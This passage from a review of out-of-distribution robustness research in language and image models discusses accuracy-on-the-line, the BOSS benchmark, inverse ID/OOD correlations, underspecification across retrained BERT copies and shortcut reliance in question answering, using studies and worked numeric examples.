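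Adding or removing some baseline models can also move the line and change every other model's effective robustness. To estimate this uncertainty, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* refits the line 1,000 times to random resamples of the models.

### Accuracy on the line

The SQuAD replication found nearly straight lines for one language task. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for them on a much larger scale, but only in image tasks. They trained more than 3,000 models on tasks such as recognising objects, classifying satellite pictures, identifying animals in wildlife-camera photos and detecting tumours in tissue samples. They compared each model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images.

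Most of the lines fit the data closely. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, the line explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the test. For satellite pictures, the line explained 98.4% of the variation in accuracy on pictures from later years. Old methods such as logistic regression lay on the same CIFAR-10 line as modern neural networks. Varying the training set from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10 moved models along the line but not above it.

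This regularity is surprising because the domain adaptation bound allows almost any OOD accuracy when the two sources differ a lot. One proposed explanation is that a weaker model rarely gets an item right that a stronger one gets wrong. If that holds on both test sets, the models' ranking cannot change much between them. This condition does not hold when the stronger model's lead comes from a shortcut, because the weaker model then correctly answers many of the items on which the shortcut fails.

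The tissue samples were the clearest exception. Researchers trained the models on slides from some hospitals and tested them on slides from another, which differed in staining and imaging. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95%. The line for wildlife photos also fit loosely, explaining 54% of the variation among models trained from scratch and 88% among models pretrained on other photos.

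Checking whether models' accuracies on familiar and unfamiliar data fall on a line normally requires labels for the unfamiliar data, and someone who has those labels can score the models directly. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to check without them. They counted how often each pair of neural networks gave the same answer on the familiar data and on the unfamiliar data. When accuracies fell on a line, the agreement rates did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. For satellite pictures, the slope was 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. For tissue samples, both lines fitted badly. On the datasets where agreement rates fell on a line, the method estimated error on the unfamiliar data to within two percentage points on average.

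Their main evidence again comes from image classifiers, and they know of no reason why agreement and accuracy must follow the same pattern. Two sentiment models that both relied on whether a review names the director would agree on nearly every review from any website, including the ones they both got wrong. A straight agreement line is useful evidence when labels are unavailable, but a few hundred labelled items would check accuracy directly.

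### More than 350 question-answering models

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, applied the method to language. They tested over 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 datasets. The ID score came from SQuAD. The OOD score was the average F1 on the other 15 datasets, which included the four test sets from the SQuAD replication and others drawn from medical articles, film plots, school textbooks and quiz questions.

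Almost all the models did worse on the other datasets than on SQuAD. Among models fully fine-tuned on SQuAD, average scores on the other datasets rose with SQuAD scores, close to a single line. Models built like BERT, T5 and GPT-2 were equally robust when fine-tuned in the same way, and the number of parameters had little to do with effective robustness. But these designs were pretrained on different corpora, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of design. Two training methods intended to improve robustness, RXF and FreeLB, left models on the same line, as did methods that adjust only a small share of the parameters.

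At any given SQuAD score, models that answered without fine-tuning did better on the other datasets than fine-tuned models did, so they formed a second, higher line. Some of these models saw a few worked examples in the prompt (in-context learning), and others saw none (zero-shot). The best fine-tuned model beat the best in-context model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but their average scores on the other datasets were similar.

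Awadalla and colleagues conclude that prompted models are more robust, which is correct if robustness means, as they define it, performing consistently on in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. But the best prompted model did no better than the fine-tuned model on the other 15 datasets. It was more consistent only because it lacked the fine-tuned model's advantage on SQuAD, some of which probably came from learning the habits of SQuAD's annotators. SQuAD also isn't strictly an in-distribution test for a zero-shot model, so the drop in its score on other datasets isn't quite comparable to a fine-tuned model's.

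Effective robustness also fell when Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of examples used to fine-tune GPT models from 16 to 1,024. They suggest that fine-tuning over-specialises a model to its task, so that it gradually loses the consistency it had as a prompted model. The larger training set didn't necessarily make the models worse on other data. With the invented line above, a model that goes from 75% to 90% on the familiar test and from 60% to 78% on the unfamiliar one gains 18 points of OOD accuracy, but its effective robustness falls from 10 points to 3.

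The standard fine-tuning method adds a new output layer that marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage. Models fine-tuned on a few examples to write out the answer instead, as they would in response to a prompt, were more robust than models with the new layer. Keeping the model's original way of producing text may preserve some of what it learned in pretraining.

### BOSS: three patterns in five tasks

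An average over 15 datasets can hide very different relations between ID and OOD scores. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, looked at each pair of ID and OOD datasets separately. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers sentiment analysis, detecting toxic comments, natural language inference (NLI), question answering, and finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. Each task has one ID dataset and three OOD datasets.

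Yuan and colleagues built BOSS because they thought earlier tests of distribution shift were too easy. Many sentiment analysis studies had trained models on one set of movie reviews and tested them on another. When Yuan and colleagues trained a T5 model on Amazon product reviews, it scored 90.9% on held-out Amazon reviews and 92.7% on IMDb movie reviews. These figures aren't quite comparable, since IMDb has no neutral reviews, but switching from products to movies did little harm. The same model scored 49.9% on tweets and 47.4% on DynaSent, a dataset that includes sentences people wrote to fool sentiment models.

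For each source of text, the BOSS researchers preferred the dataset that caused the largest drop in performance. BOSS is therefore good at revealing weaknesses, but its average drop is larger than a user should expect from an arbitrary change of data.

To get models with a range of ID scores, Yuan and colleagues varied the size of the model, the length of training, the number of training examples and the share of parameters they adjusted. They describe three patterns:

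| Pattern as ID score rises | Where it occurred | Explanation suggested by Yuan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OOD score rises in a straight line | Sentiment, names, most toxicity tests | What the model learns about the task carries over |
| OOD score rises slowly, then quickly | Question answering | The model learns shortcuts first and the task later |
| OOD score falls, then rises | Mainly NLI | A shortcut such as word overlap misleads mid-level models, and better ones learn to ignore it |

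The most common pattern was a straight line with a slope below one. Models with higher ID scores also had higher OOD scores, but each additional ID point brought less than one additional OOD point, so the gap between the two scores widened as models improved.

The bend in the question-answering results may come from the scale used. Yuan and colleagues fitted their lines to unscaled scores, on which a straight logit line can look bent. On the invented line above, an increase in ID accuracy from 50% to 75% comes with a 25-point increase in OOD accuracy, and so does an increase from 75% to 90%. OOD accuracy therefore appears to rise faster at higher ID accuracy, even though the relation between the odds stays the same. The explanation about shortcuts may still be right, but the bend alone is weak evidence for it.

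The V-shaped pattern is also shallow in the main example, a group of models trained on MultiNLI and tested on ANLI, whose writers composed hypotheses to fool NLI models. As accuracy on MultiNLI rose from about 30% to 90%, accuracy on ANLI stayed between about 28% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. Almost none of the improvement on MultiNLI carried over to ANLI, so the direction of the small changes on ANLI hardly matters to a user.

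One pair of datasets fitted none of the three patterns. As models improved on Civil Comments, a collection of public comments labelled for toxicity, they got steadily worse on AdvCivil, which a program made by altering the same comments to mislead a model. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the alterations removed shortcuts the better models relied on.

Their results for prompted models suggest that some of the falling line may reflect the different balance of labels in the two datasets rather than the altered wording. T0-3B scored 10.6% on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil, while LLaMA with worked examples scored 89.7% and 20.2%. Toxic comments make up about a tenth of Civil Comments and four-fifths of AdvCivil, so these are roughly the scores one would expect if T0-3B called almost every comment toxic and LLaMA almost none. A fine-tuned model that learned how rare toxic comments are in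 Civil Comments would gain there and lose on AdvCivil.

BOSS also allows a comparison between fine-tuned and prompted models on each task. The fine-tuned model is T5, except in named entity recognition, where it is DeBERTa. The prompted model is GPT-3.5 Turbo, a leading commercial model of early 2023, with worked examples from the ID dataset in its prompt. The last two columns show averages over the three OOD datasets.

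| Task | Fine-tuned, ID | GPT-3.5 Turbo, ID | Fine-tuned, OOD | GPT-3.5 Turbo, OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 87.8 | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| Toxic comments | 88.6 | 60.2 | 59.6 | 70.4 |
| NLI | 89.4 | 68.1 | 45.5 | 49.5 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 82.8 | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| Names | 79.9 | 40.2 | 54.2 | 43.7 |

The fine-tuned model scored higher on every in-distribution (ID) test, but the prompted model had the better out-of-distribution (OOD) average in four of the five tasks. Choosing by ID score would therefore usually have meant picking the model that did worse on the other datasets.

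The prompted model's lead in question answering comes entirely from one dataset, SearchQA, where it scored 64.1 and the fine-tuned model scored 37.5. SearchQA takes its questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and a large model may know many of the answers without reading the passage. On questions about news articles, the fine-tuned model led by 13 points. Yuan and colleagues warn that it is unclear which of these public datasets are out-of-distribution for the commercial models.

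### When higher scores go with lower robustness

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that inverse correlations between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance are more common than earlier studies suggested. They list five patterns that a scatter plot of the two can show, taking the first four from an earlier study of image models by Wenzel and colleagues.

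| Shape of the plot | What it suggests |
| --- | --- |
| Rising line | The shift is mild, and improvements carry over |
| Vertical line | Models with the same ID score rely on different features, some of which fail on the new data |
| Flat line at a low OOD score | The shift is so severe that nothing useful carries over |
| No clear trend | As with the vertical line, the training data leave several solutions open, but the models also differ in ID score |
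| Falling line | Features that help on the familiar data do harm on the new data |

Wenzel and colleagues had reported no cases in which OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. Teney and colleagues looked for such a case in the tissue samples that had been the main exception to accuracy on the line. They retrained only the last layer of ten pretrained networks, using ten random starting points for each and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. Among models built on the same network, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The differences in ID accuracy were small, and in some cases the pattern was visible only in an enlarged plot.

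They then trained 24,000 more models with a penalty for relying on the same features as one another. These models covered a wider range of accuracies, which made the pattern easier to see. For some networks, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy and then fell, the reverse of the V-shape that Yuan and colleagues found for NLI. A developer who kept training until ID accuracy stopped improving would have passed the point of highest accuracy on slides from a new hospital.

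To explain why others had missed this, Teney and colleagues replotted their 1,000 models, keeping only those trained for ten passes and combining all ten networks in one plot. The falling lines disappeared, and the dots formed the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. Earlier studies had mostly compared different architectures, which often learn similar solutions, and had seldom followed one model through its training. Their plots therefore covered only part of the range of possible models.

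This shows that a rising or vertical line can hide a trade-off, but not how often one exists in practice. The 24,000 extra models came from a method designed to produce unusual solutions, and few developers would choose to build them. However, more ordinary training methods also produced inverse correlations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, including one of bird photos and one of research papers. In those cases, a developer who used ID accuracy to decide when to stop training would have picked a model with lower OOD accuracy than the best one available.

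Most of the evidence for language comes from reanalyzing earlier experiments. Teney and colleagues reexamined one paper's results and found a clear inverse correlation between ID and OOD scores on three NLI benchmarks with severe shifts. The same paper's question-answering experiments involved milder shifts and showed a positive correlation. This fits the results from BOSS and the SQuAD replication, in which OOD scores rose with ID scores for question answering but not for NLI. The inverse correlation also fits the invented movie-review example, where the model with the best ID score does worst once the shortcut fails.

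### Why a straight line can be a bad sign

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that a test meant to detect reliance on shortcuts should not produce a strong rising line. Such a test must contain data on which the shortcut does harm, so models that rely on it more would do better on the ID test and worse on the OOD test. If the plot does show a strong rising line, the test is "misspecified", meaning unsuited to its purpose, because the shortcut still works on the supposedly unfamiliar data. Some other researchers treat rising lines as evidence that shortcuts do little harm in practice.

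In the movie-review example, the director cue might be right 88% of the time on a second website, compared with 90% on the first. The model that looks only for the director would still beat the model that reads the reviews, and a plot of the results would make improving the ID score look like the way to become robust.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a medical case in which this mistake would be serious. A model learned to recognise collapsed lungs from images, many of which showed a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube to treat a collapsed lung after diagnosing it, so a model that relies on the tube can miss untreated patients. If images from a second hospital also show mostly treated patients, the model will do well there too.

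Salaudeen and colleagues found accuracy on the line in most of the widely used OOD datasets they examined. Most of these are image datasets, but according to Stanford HAI, the researchers also found spurious correlations in the text of Civil Comments. The final version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* lists the few datasets that pass and recommends looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that change which patterns hold.

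A plot can also show a rising line on a suitable test if all the models rely on the shortcut to the same degree. Suppose three models each use the director shortcut on half of the reviews and read the rest with an accuracy of 75%, 85% or 95%. Their ID accuracies are 82.5%, 87.5% and 92.5%. On a website where the shortcut is right only 10% of the time, they score 42.5%, 47.5% and 52.5%. The better readers still score higher, although every model has lost 40 points. A rising line is therefore stronger evidence against a test when the models are known to differ in how much they use the shortcut. This is also why Teney and colleagues wanted a wider range of models.

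A test can be unsuitable even if models' scores on it don't fall on a straight line with their in-distribution scores, because it may be so hard that every model guesses. The argument applies only to tests of shortcut reliance. A company that will use its model on Amazon reviews can still learn something useful from a straight line between SQuAD and Amazon scores, whether or not the models rely on shortcuts.

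Even when models with higher ID accuracy do better on an OOD test set as a whole, they can also do worse on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched OOD test sets for groups of similar items on which this happened. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that they trained thousands of models and looked for examples that the best of them got wrong. The researchers separated out items that were simply hard to classify, and found that in some cases the remaining group made up over half of the test set.

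Almost any test contains a few items that a weaker model gets right and a stronger one gets wrong, so the size of these groups is more informative than their existence. Because the researchers chose the items by how models performed on them, the falling lines within the groups will look steeper than they would for a group chosen in advance, for example by topic or author.

### Ranking models after the same training

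The newest argument for in-distribution testing concerns how to rank models. When language models are evaluated by prompting, their rankings differ a great deal from one benchmark to another, even when the benchmarks are supposed to measure similar abilities. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) attributes much of this disagreement to models being unequally prepared for the benchmarks. It applies Hardt's proposal to fine-tune every model on the same task data, here the benchmark's own training set, before testing it.

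The researchers tried this with 61 open models, none larger than 14 billion parameters, on 24 benchmarks, including MultiNLI, SST-2, BoolQ and GSM8K. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, on up to 50,000 examples, which produced 1,464 models. For every pair of benchmarks, they then calculated how well the two rankings of the models agreed.

| Average agreement between rankings | Kendall's τ without training | Pairs of models in the same order | Kendall's τ after training | Pairs of models in the same order |
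| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 76% | 0.76 | 88% |
| Pairs of language-understanding benchmarks | 0.54 | 77% | 0.75 | 88% |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 78% | 0.84 | 92% |
| NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google) with the others | 0.23 | 62% | 0.74 | 87% |

(The percentages follow from τ if there are no ties.) Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. After fine-tuning, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, which suggests that the models differed mainly in one general ability to learn tasks. A base model's prediction loss also predicted its ranking after fine-tuning, which supports the idea that fine-tuning revealed existing differences rather than creating new ones.

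The models ranged in size from 70 million parameters to about 200 times that, and rankings agree more easily when models differ greatly in ability. This cannot explain the improvement, because both comparisons used the same models, but it means that the order of two similar models is less certain than an average τ of 0.76 suggests. The researchers also left out six benchmarks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. The method may be less reliable on benchmarks like those.

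This is a strong case for in-distribution scores for someone who plans to fine-tune a model on their own data, because the model that learns other tasks best from labelled examples will probably learn the new one well too. Zhang and colleagues recommend the method for that purpose and say that direct evaluation is still useful for judging how a model performs without further training.

However, the agreement between rankings is not evidence of robustness, because every score in the second comparison is in-distribution in the strict sense. The researchers trained one copy of each model on MultiNLI and another on ANLI, then tested each copy on the benchmark it was trained on. They did not test the MultiNLI copy on ANLI. When Yuan and colleagues ran that kind of test with a T5 model, its accuracy was 89.4% on MultiNLI and 36.2% on ANLI.

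Rankings also don't measure the size of a drop. If every model lost 40 points on unfamiliar data, as in the example with three readers, the order would stay the same and Kendall's τ would be 1, even though the best model would be wrong nearly half the time.

Consistent success at learning from training sets also doesn't show what the models learn. If two datasets each contain a shortcut, the model that picks up patterns fastest may come first on both because it finds both shortcuts. Fine-tuning may add to the problem. Awadalla and colleagues found that training GPT models on more SQuAD examples lowered their effective robustness. To find out whether the highest-ranked models are also the most robust, researchers would have to take the copies fine-tuned on one benchmark and test them on data from another source without further training.

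## Equal scores, different behaviour: repeated training and multiple shifted tests

Models that differ in design, size and training data can differ in robustness for many reasons. Researchers can rule out most of these reasons by training one model many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. If the copies have nearly the same in-distribution (ID) score but behave differently on other data, the score can't explain the difference. Other researchers test one model on several unfamiliar datasets and check whether the results agree.

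### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained parameters and used the same training examples. Only the order of the examples and the starting values of the small classifier on top of BERT changed. They tested each copy on 9,815 held-out MultiNLI items and on HANS, the challenge set where word overlap is misleading for half of the pairs.

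The table shows the spread of accuracy across the 100 copies. In all the HANS rows, the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise but does not follow from it.

| Test | Lowest | Average | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, all pairs of this kind | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0% | 19% | 66% |
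| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Much of the 1.2-point spread on MultiNLI could be due to chance. On average, two copies gave different labels to 6.9% of the items, or about 677. If chance decided which copy was right on those items, the scores of 100 equally good copies would spread over nearly a point. The spread on HANS is far too large to explain this way. Each of the last three rows covers about 1,000 pairs, so the margin of error is about four points at most.

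The best copy's 55% is better than guessing, even though HANS has only two labels. Every copy also got at least 93% of the entailed pairs in the same category right, so the best copy could often tell the two kinds apart. It was still far worse than people at rejecting the non-entailed pairs.

The single copy in the original HANS paper scored 0% on sentences with the subject and object swapped, the bottom of this range. A researcher who happened to train the 66% copy might have concluded that BERT understands word order fairly well. But all 100 copies failed on passive sentences, so any single run would have revealed that weakness.

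### Why the in-distribution test cannot separate the copies

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models with about the same in-distribution score. The developer gets one of these models more or less at random, which is a problem if they behave differently where people use them.

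Suppose, for example, that the director's name in the invented movie reviews points to the right label in 85% of the original reviews instead of 90%. A model that looks only for the name then scores 85%, and so does a model that reads the reviews. A model that uses the name on any random share of the reviews and reads the rest also scores 85%. On the website where the name is right only 10% of the time, these models score anywhere from 10% to 85%. Testing them on more reviews from the original collection would not help choose between them.

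By contrast, when the name was right 90% of the time, training for the highest ID score favoured models that used it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and expect it in every copy. Large differences between copies are therefore a sign of underspecification. They also mean that a developer could get a more robust model without losing ID accuracy, if there were a way to find one.

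So few MultiNLI pairs contradict the overlap shortcut that the dataset doesn't determine whether a model learns it. Two copies of a model could treat those pairs in opposite ways and still get almost the same in-distribution score.

McCoy and colleagues explain the variation by the shape of the loss surface, which gives the training loss for every possible setting of a network's parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss until the loss reaches a low point. A large network has many low points with similar loss. The random starting values and the order of the examples determine which one a run reaches, and models at different low points can behave differently on HANS.

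Later work on the same 100 copies supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that did relatively well on the overlap pairs and those that failed badly lie in separate basins of the loss surface. The better copies used sentence structure, while the others treated a sentence almost as an unordered collection of words.

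McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the variation. Researchers could design models with stronger built-in preferences for certain kinds of solution, or they could train on data that covers more sentence structures. Broader data would remove low points in the training loss where a model ignores those structures, but only for the structures that researchers thought to include.

People often train several copies of a model and keep the one with the best validation score, but this may achieve little. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 runs of BERT-Base on MRPC, a paraphrase task from GLUE. The 15% of runs that scored best on the validation items beat the average on the test items by only 0.09 percentage points. Test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimated variation in true ID accuracy was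 only 0.21 points. For BERT-Large, the corresponding figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so a good validation score was more likely to indicate a better model. Both comparisons concern ID accuracy, so they are not evidence that the chosen copy will be more robust.

### Changing the seed in pretraining

McCoy and colleagues started all their copies from one pretrained BERT. D'Amour and colleagues instead pretrained BERT-Large five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version on MultiNLI 20 times. The resulting 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the matched items. The researchers also tested them on HANS and on a set of stress tests that alter ordinary NLI items, for example by adding spelling errors or the meaningless phrase "and true is true".

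The 100 models were ranked by MultiNLI accuracy and by accuracy on each stress test. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation with the MultiNLI ranking was 0.07 for HANS and at most 0.18 for the negation, antonym, word overlap and numerical reasoning tests. It was highest for the spelling error test, at about 0.4.

These low correlations are consistent with the rising lines that researchers find when they compare different models. Those models can differ by tens of points in ID accuracy, while these 100 copies differ by one point, much of it probably noise. The ID score is therefore still useful for choosing between a model at 70% and one at 90%, but it is almost no help in predicting how copies at 83.8% and 84.2% will do on HANS.

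The pretraining seed still affected the models' results after fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues compared the variation between the five groups of models with the variation within each group, using a ratio that would be about 1 if the pretraining seed made no difference. The ratio was 1.7 for matched MultiNLI accuracy, 5 for HANS and 25 for one of the spelling tests. These ratios are rough because there were only five pretrained versions, but they suggest that a developer who downloads a pretrained model also gets some of its weaknesses, and that repeating only the fine-tuning will understate how much the results could vary.

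Some of the differences concerned social stereotypes. Among 20 copies fine-tuned from one pretrained version to judge how similar two sentences are, some tended to treat "man" as incompatible with "receptionist" or "nurse", and others did not. In a larger group that also included different pretraining seeds, the strength of these associations had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with accuracy on the similarity task. On StereoSet, which tests how far a language model prefers stereotyped sentences to other sensible ones, the five pretrained versions differed by 3.35 points overall. That was more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, which differed in size, design and training data. A bias audit of one copy may therefore not apply to a retrained one.

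A copy's score on one stress test was also usually a poor guide to its score on another. Apart from pairs that test the same weakness, such as the matched and mismatched versions of the spelling test, most correlations were between −0.3 and 0.5. Scores on HANS and the Word Overlap test had a correlation of 0.2, although their names suggest that they measure much the same thing.

### Seven unfamiliar tests for the same model

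In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) studied such disagreements in newer and larger open models: four sizes of OPT (2022), three of OLMo2 (2024) and the 3-billion-parameter version of SmolLM (2025). They fine-tuned each model on 32, 64 or 128 examples from SNLI or MultiNLI, then tested it on the other dataset and six more.

The models answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the premise entails the hypothesis. Boglioni and colleagues removed all neutral items because datasets use that label differently. This left two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% on every test. The table shows average accuracy over three runs for models trained on 128 SNLI examples. For each run, the researchers kept the version with the best SNLI score.

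| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B | SmolLM 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| MultiNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% | 90.5% |
| SciTail (from science exams) | 76.8% | 60.7% | 62.6% |
| RTE (general entailment) | 70.7% | 70.9% | 73.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% | 68.8% |
| ANLI (written to fool models) | 53.0% | 65.4% | 65.0% |
| WNLI (pronoun puzzles) | 52.0% | 73.9% | 66.0% |
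| PAWS (sentences with scrambled words) | 49.7% | 69.6% | 76.3% |

OPT 30B scored 86.0% on MultiNLI, which suggests that it copes fairly well with unfamiliar text, but its 49.7% on PAWS is no better than guessing. Each score applies only to the change tested, so neither justifies calling the model robust or fragile in general. Some of the drop on PAWS may come from a difference in the task, because PAWS is a paraphrase detection dataset.

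The choice of test also changes which model looks best. OPT 30B and SmolLM scored within about a point of each other on SNLI, but OPT 30B led by 14 points on SciTail and trailed by 27 on PAWS. Every model did badly on at least one of the seven tests, and no test was hard for all of them.

These newer models also varied between runs. For OPT 30B trained on SNLI, the published spread over three runs was 0.1 points on SNLI and 5.6 on HANS, the same pattern as in the BERT studies. But the runs may have differed in more than their seeds, and three runs are too few to estimate the range. For OPT 30B trained on MultiNLI, even the ID score had a spread of 5.9 points. This instability is not surprising with 128 training examples, and it may be smaller with a full training set.

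### Removing the effect of the in-distribution score

A model usually improves on many tests at once while it learns a task. Its scores on two unfamiliar datasets can therefore rise together simply because its ID score is rising. Boglioni and colleagues wanted to know whether the datasets still agree after removing this common effect. For each fine-tuning run, they followed these steps:

1. Save copies of the model at several points in the run, called checkpoints, and score each one on the ID test and on every unfamiliar test.
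2. For each unfamiliar test, fit a curve that predicts the score on that test from the ID score.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual score at each checkpoint. The remainder, called the residual, is positive when the model does better than its ID score predicts.
4. Calculate the correlation between the residuals for two unfamiliar tests.

The residual is again effective robustness, but the trend comes from checkpoints of one model rather than from different models. The correlation between two sets of residuals is called a partial correlation. In an invented example with two tests, X and Y, the fitted lines predict gains of 0.5 points on X and 0.7 points on Y for each extra ID point.

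| Checkpoint | ID score | X, predicted | X, actual | X, residual | Y, predicted | Y, actual | Y, residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 55 | 57 | +2 | 55 | 54 | −1 |
| 2 | 70 | 60 | 58 | −2 | 62 | 61 | −1 |
| 3 | 80 | 65 | 63 | −2 | 69 | 74 | +5 |
| 4 | 90 | 70 | 72 | +2 | 76 | 73 | −3 |

The scores on X and Y have a correlation of +0.80, because both mostly rise with the in-distribution (ID) score. The residuals have a correlation of −0.67, so when this model does better on X than its ID score predicts, it tends to do worse than predicted on Y.

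Boglioni and colleagues found no general pattern in the real partial correlations. The same two tests could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another, and agreement was not consistently stronger for larger models or for any particular training set. Changing the training set could reverse the sign even for a single model. For SmolLM, the partial correlation between WNLI and SciTail was +0.60 after training on MultiNLI and −0.48 after training on SNLI.

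The numbers also depend heavily on the curve used in the second step. The main results use a flexible curve, and an appendix repeats the analysis with straight lines. The table compares the two for SciTail and PAWS after training on 128 SNLI examples.

| Model | Partial correlation, flexible curve | Partial correlation, straight line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM 3B | +0.83 | +0.12 |
| OPT 30B | +0.40 | −0.03 |
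| OLMo2 13B | −0.63 | +0.97 |
| OLMo2 32B | −0.54 | +0.02 |

A good reason to prefer the flexible curve is that, if the true relation bends, a straight line leaves some of the ID score's effect in both sets of residuals, which can create a correlation between them. The flexible curve also fitted better, with an average error of 1.4 points against 1.9 for the straight line. But the method can turn a correlation of −0.63 into one of +0.97, so it does not measure the relation between two tests precisely.

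OLMo2 13B also scored close to chance, with 54.7% on SciTail and 54.8% on PAWS, so most of the change in its scores during training was probably noise. The absence of a pattern is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, because noise could hide a real one. The differences in accuracy, such as OPT 30B's 36-point gap between MultiNLI and PAWS, are stronger evidence for using several tests because they don't depend on a fitted curve.

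SmolLM's partial correlations were higher on average than those of OPT 2.7B, a model of similar size. Boglioni and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models generalise more consistently. However, SmolLM is only one model, and OLMo2, which is also newer than OPT, had many strong correlations, both positive and negative. But OLMo2 32B's scores on the unfamiliar tests changed fairly smoothly during training, while OPT 30B's fluctuated. Stopping training slightly earlier or later could therefore change a conclusion about the robustness of a model like OPT 30B.

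The study covers only NLI, small training samples and models of up to about 30 billion parameters. Most of its checks for whether the models had seen the test sets in pretraining were inconclusive.

### Unfamiliar tests and known shortcuts

Researchers often treat a good out-of-distribution (OOD) score as evidence that a model does not rely on shortcuts. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested this for question answering in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* They ranked ten models, five popular ones trained on SQuAD and five they trained themselves, by their scores on SQuAD and five other datasets. They then ranked the same models by their reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question, or choosing the first name in the passage when the question begins with "Who".

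To measure a model's reliance on a shortcut, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it cannot. A model that got 90% of the first group right and 81% of the second would have a relative drop of 10%. Averaged over the five shortcuts, the ten models' drops ranged from 3.6% to 7.2%.

The middle column of the table gives Kendall's τ, which measures how well each dataset's ranking of the models agreed with their ranking by shortcut reliance. The last column gives results from a further experiment, in which the researchers trained RoBERTa-Large on each dataset and measured its average drop on the SQuAD questions.

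| Dataset | Kendall's τ with the shortcut ranking | Shortcut reliance after training on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

(The paper also gives 0.87 for TriviaQA in a separate table, but the published ranks imply about 0.8.)

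The ordinary SQuAD score was a much better guide to shortcut reliance than the SearchQA or NaturalQuestions score. A τ of 0.70 means that about 85% of model pairs are in the same order on the benchmark and on shortcut reliance, while a τ of 0.09 means that about 55% are, close to the 50% expected by chance. The model with the best NaturalQuestions score had an average drop of 4.7%, compared with 3.6% for the least shortcut-reliant model.

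SQuAD has an advantage in this comparison because the ID score and the measure of shortcut reliance come from the same questions. With only ten models, small differences in τ mean little. TriviaQA's lead over SQuAD amounts to about two or three of the 45 model pairs. The gap between SQuAD and NaturalQuestions is about 14 pairs, which is harder to dismiss.

Štefánik and colleagues suspected that the shortcuts that work on SQuAD also work on some OOD datasets. The last column partly supports this, since models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on the shortcuts about five times as much as the model trained on SQuAD. But those models were also answering unfamiliar questions, and the ones that a shortcut can't solve may be harder for them. Shared shortcuts don't explain the rankings, because the TriviaQA ranking agreed best with the shortcut ranking and the SearchQA ranking agreed poorly.

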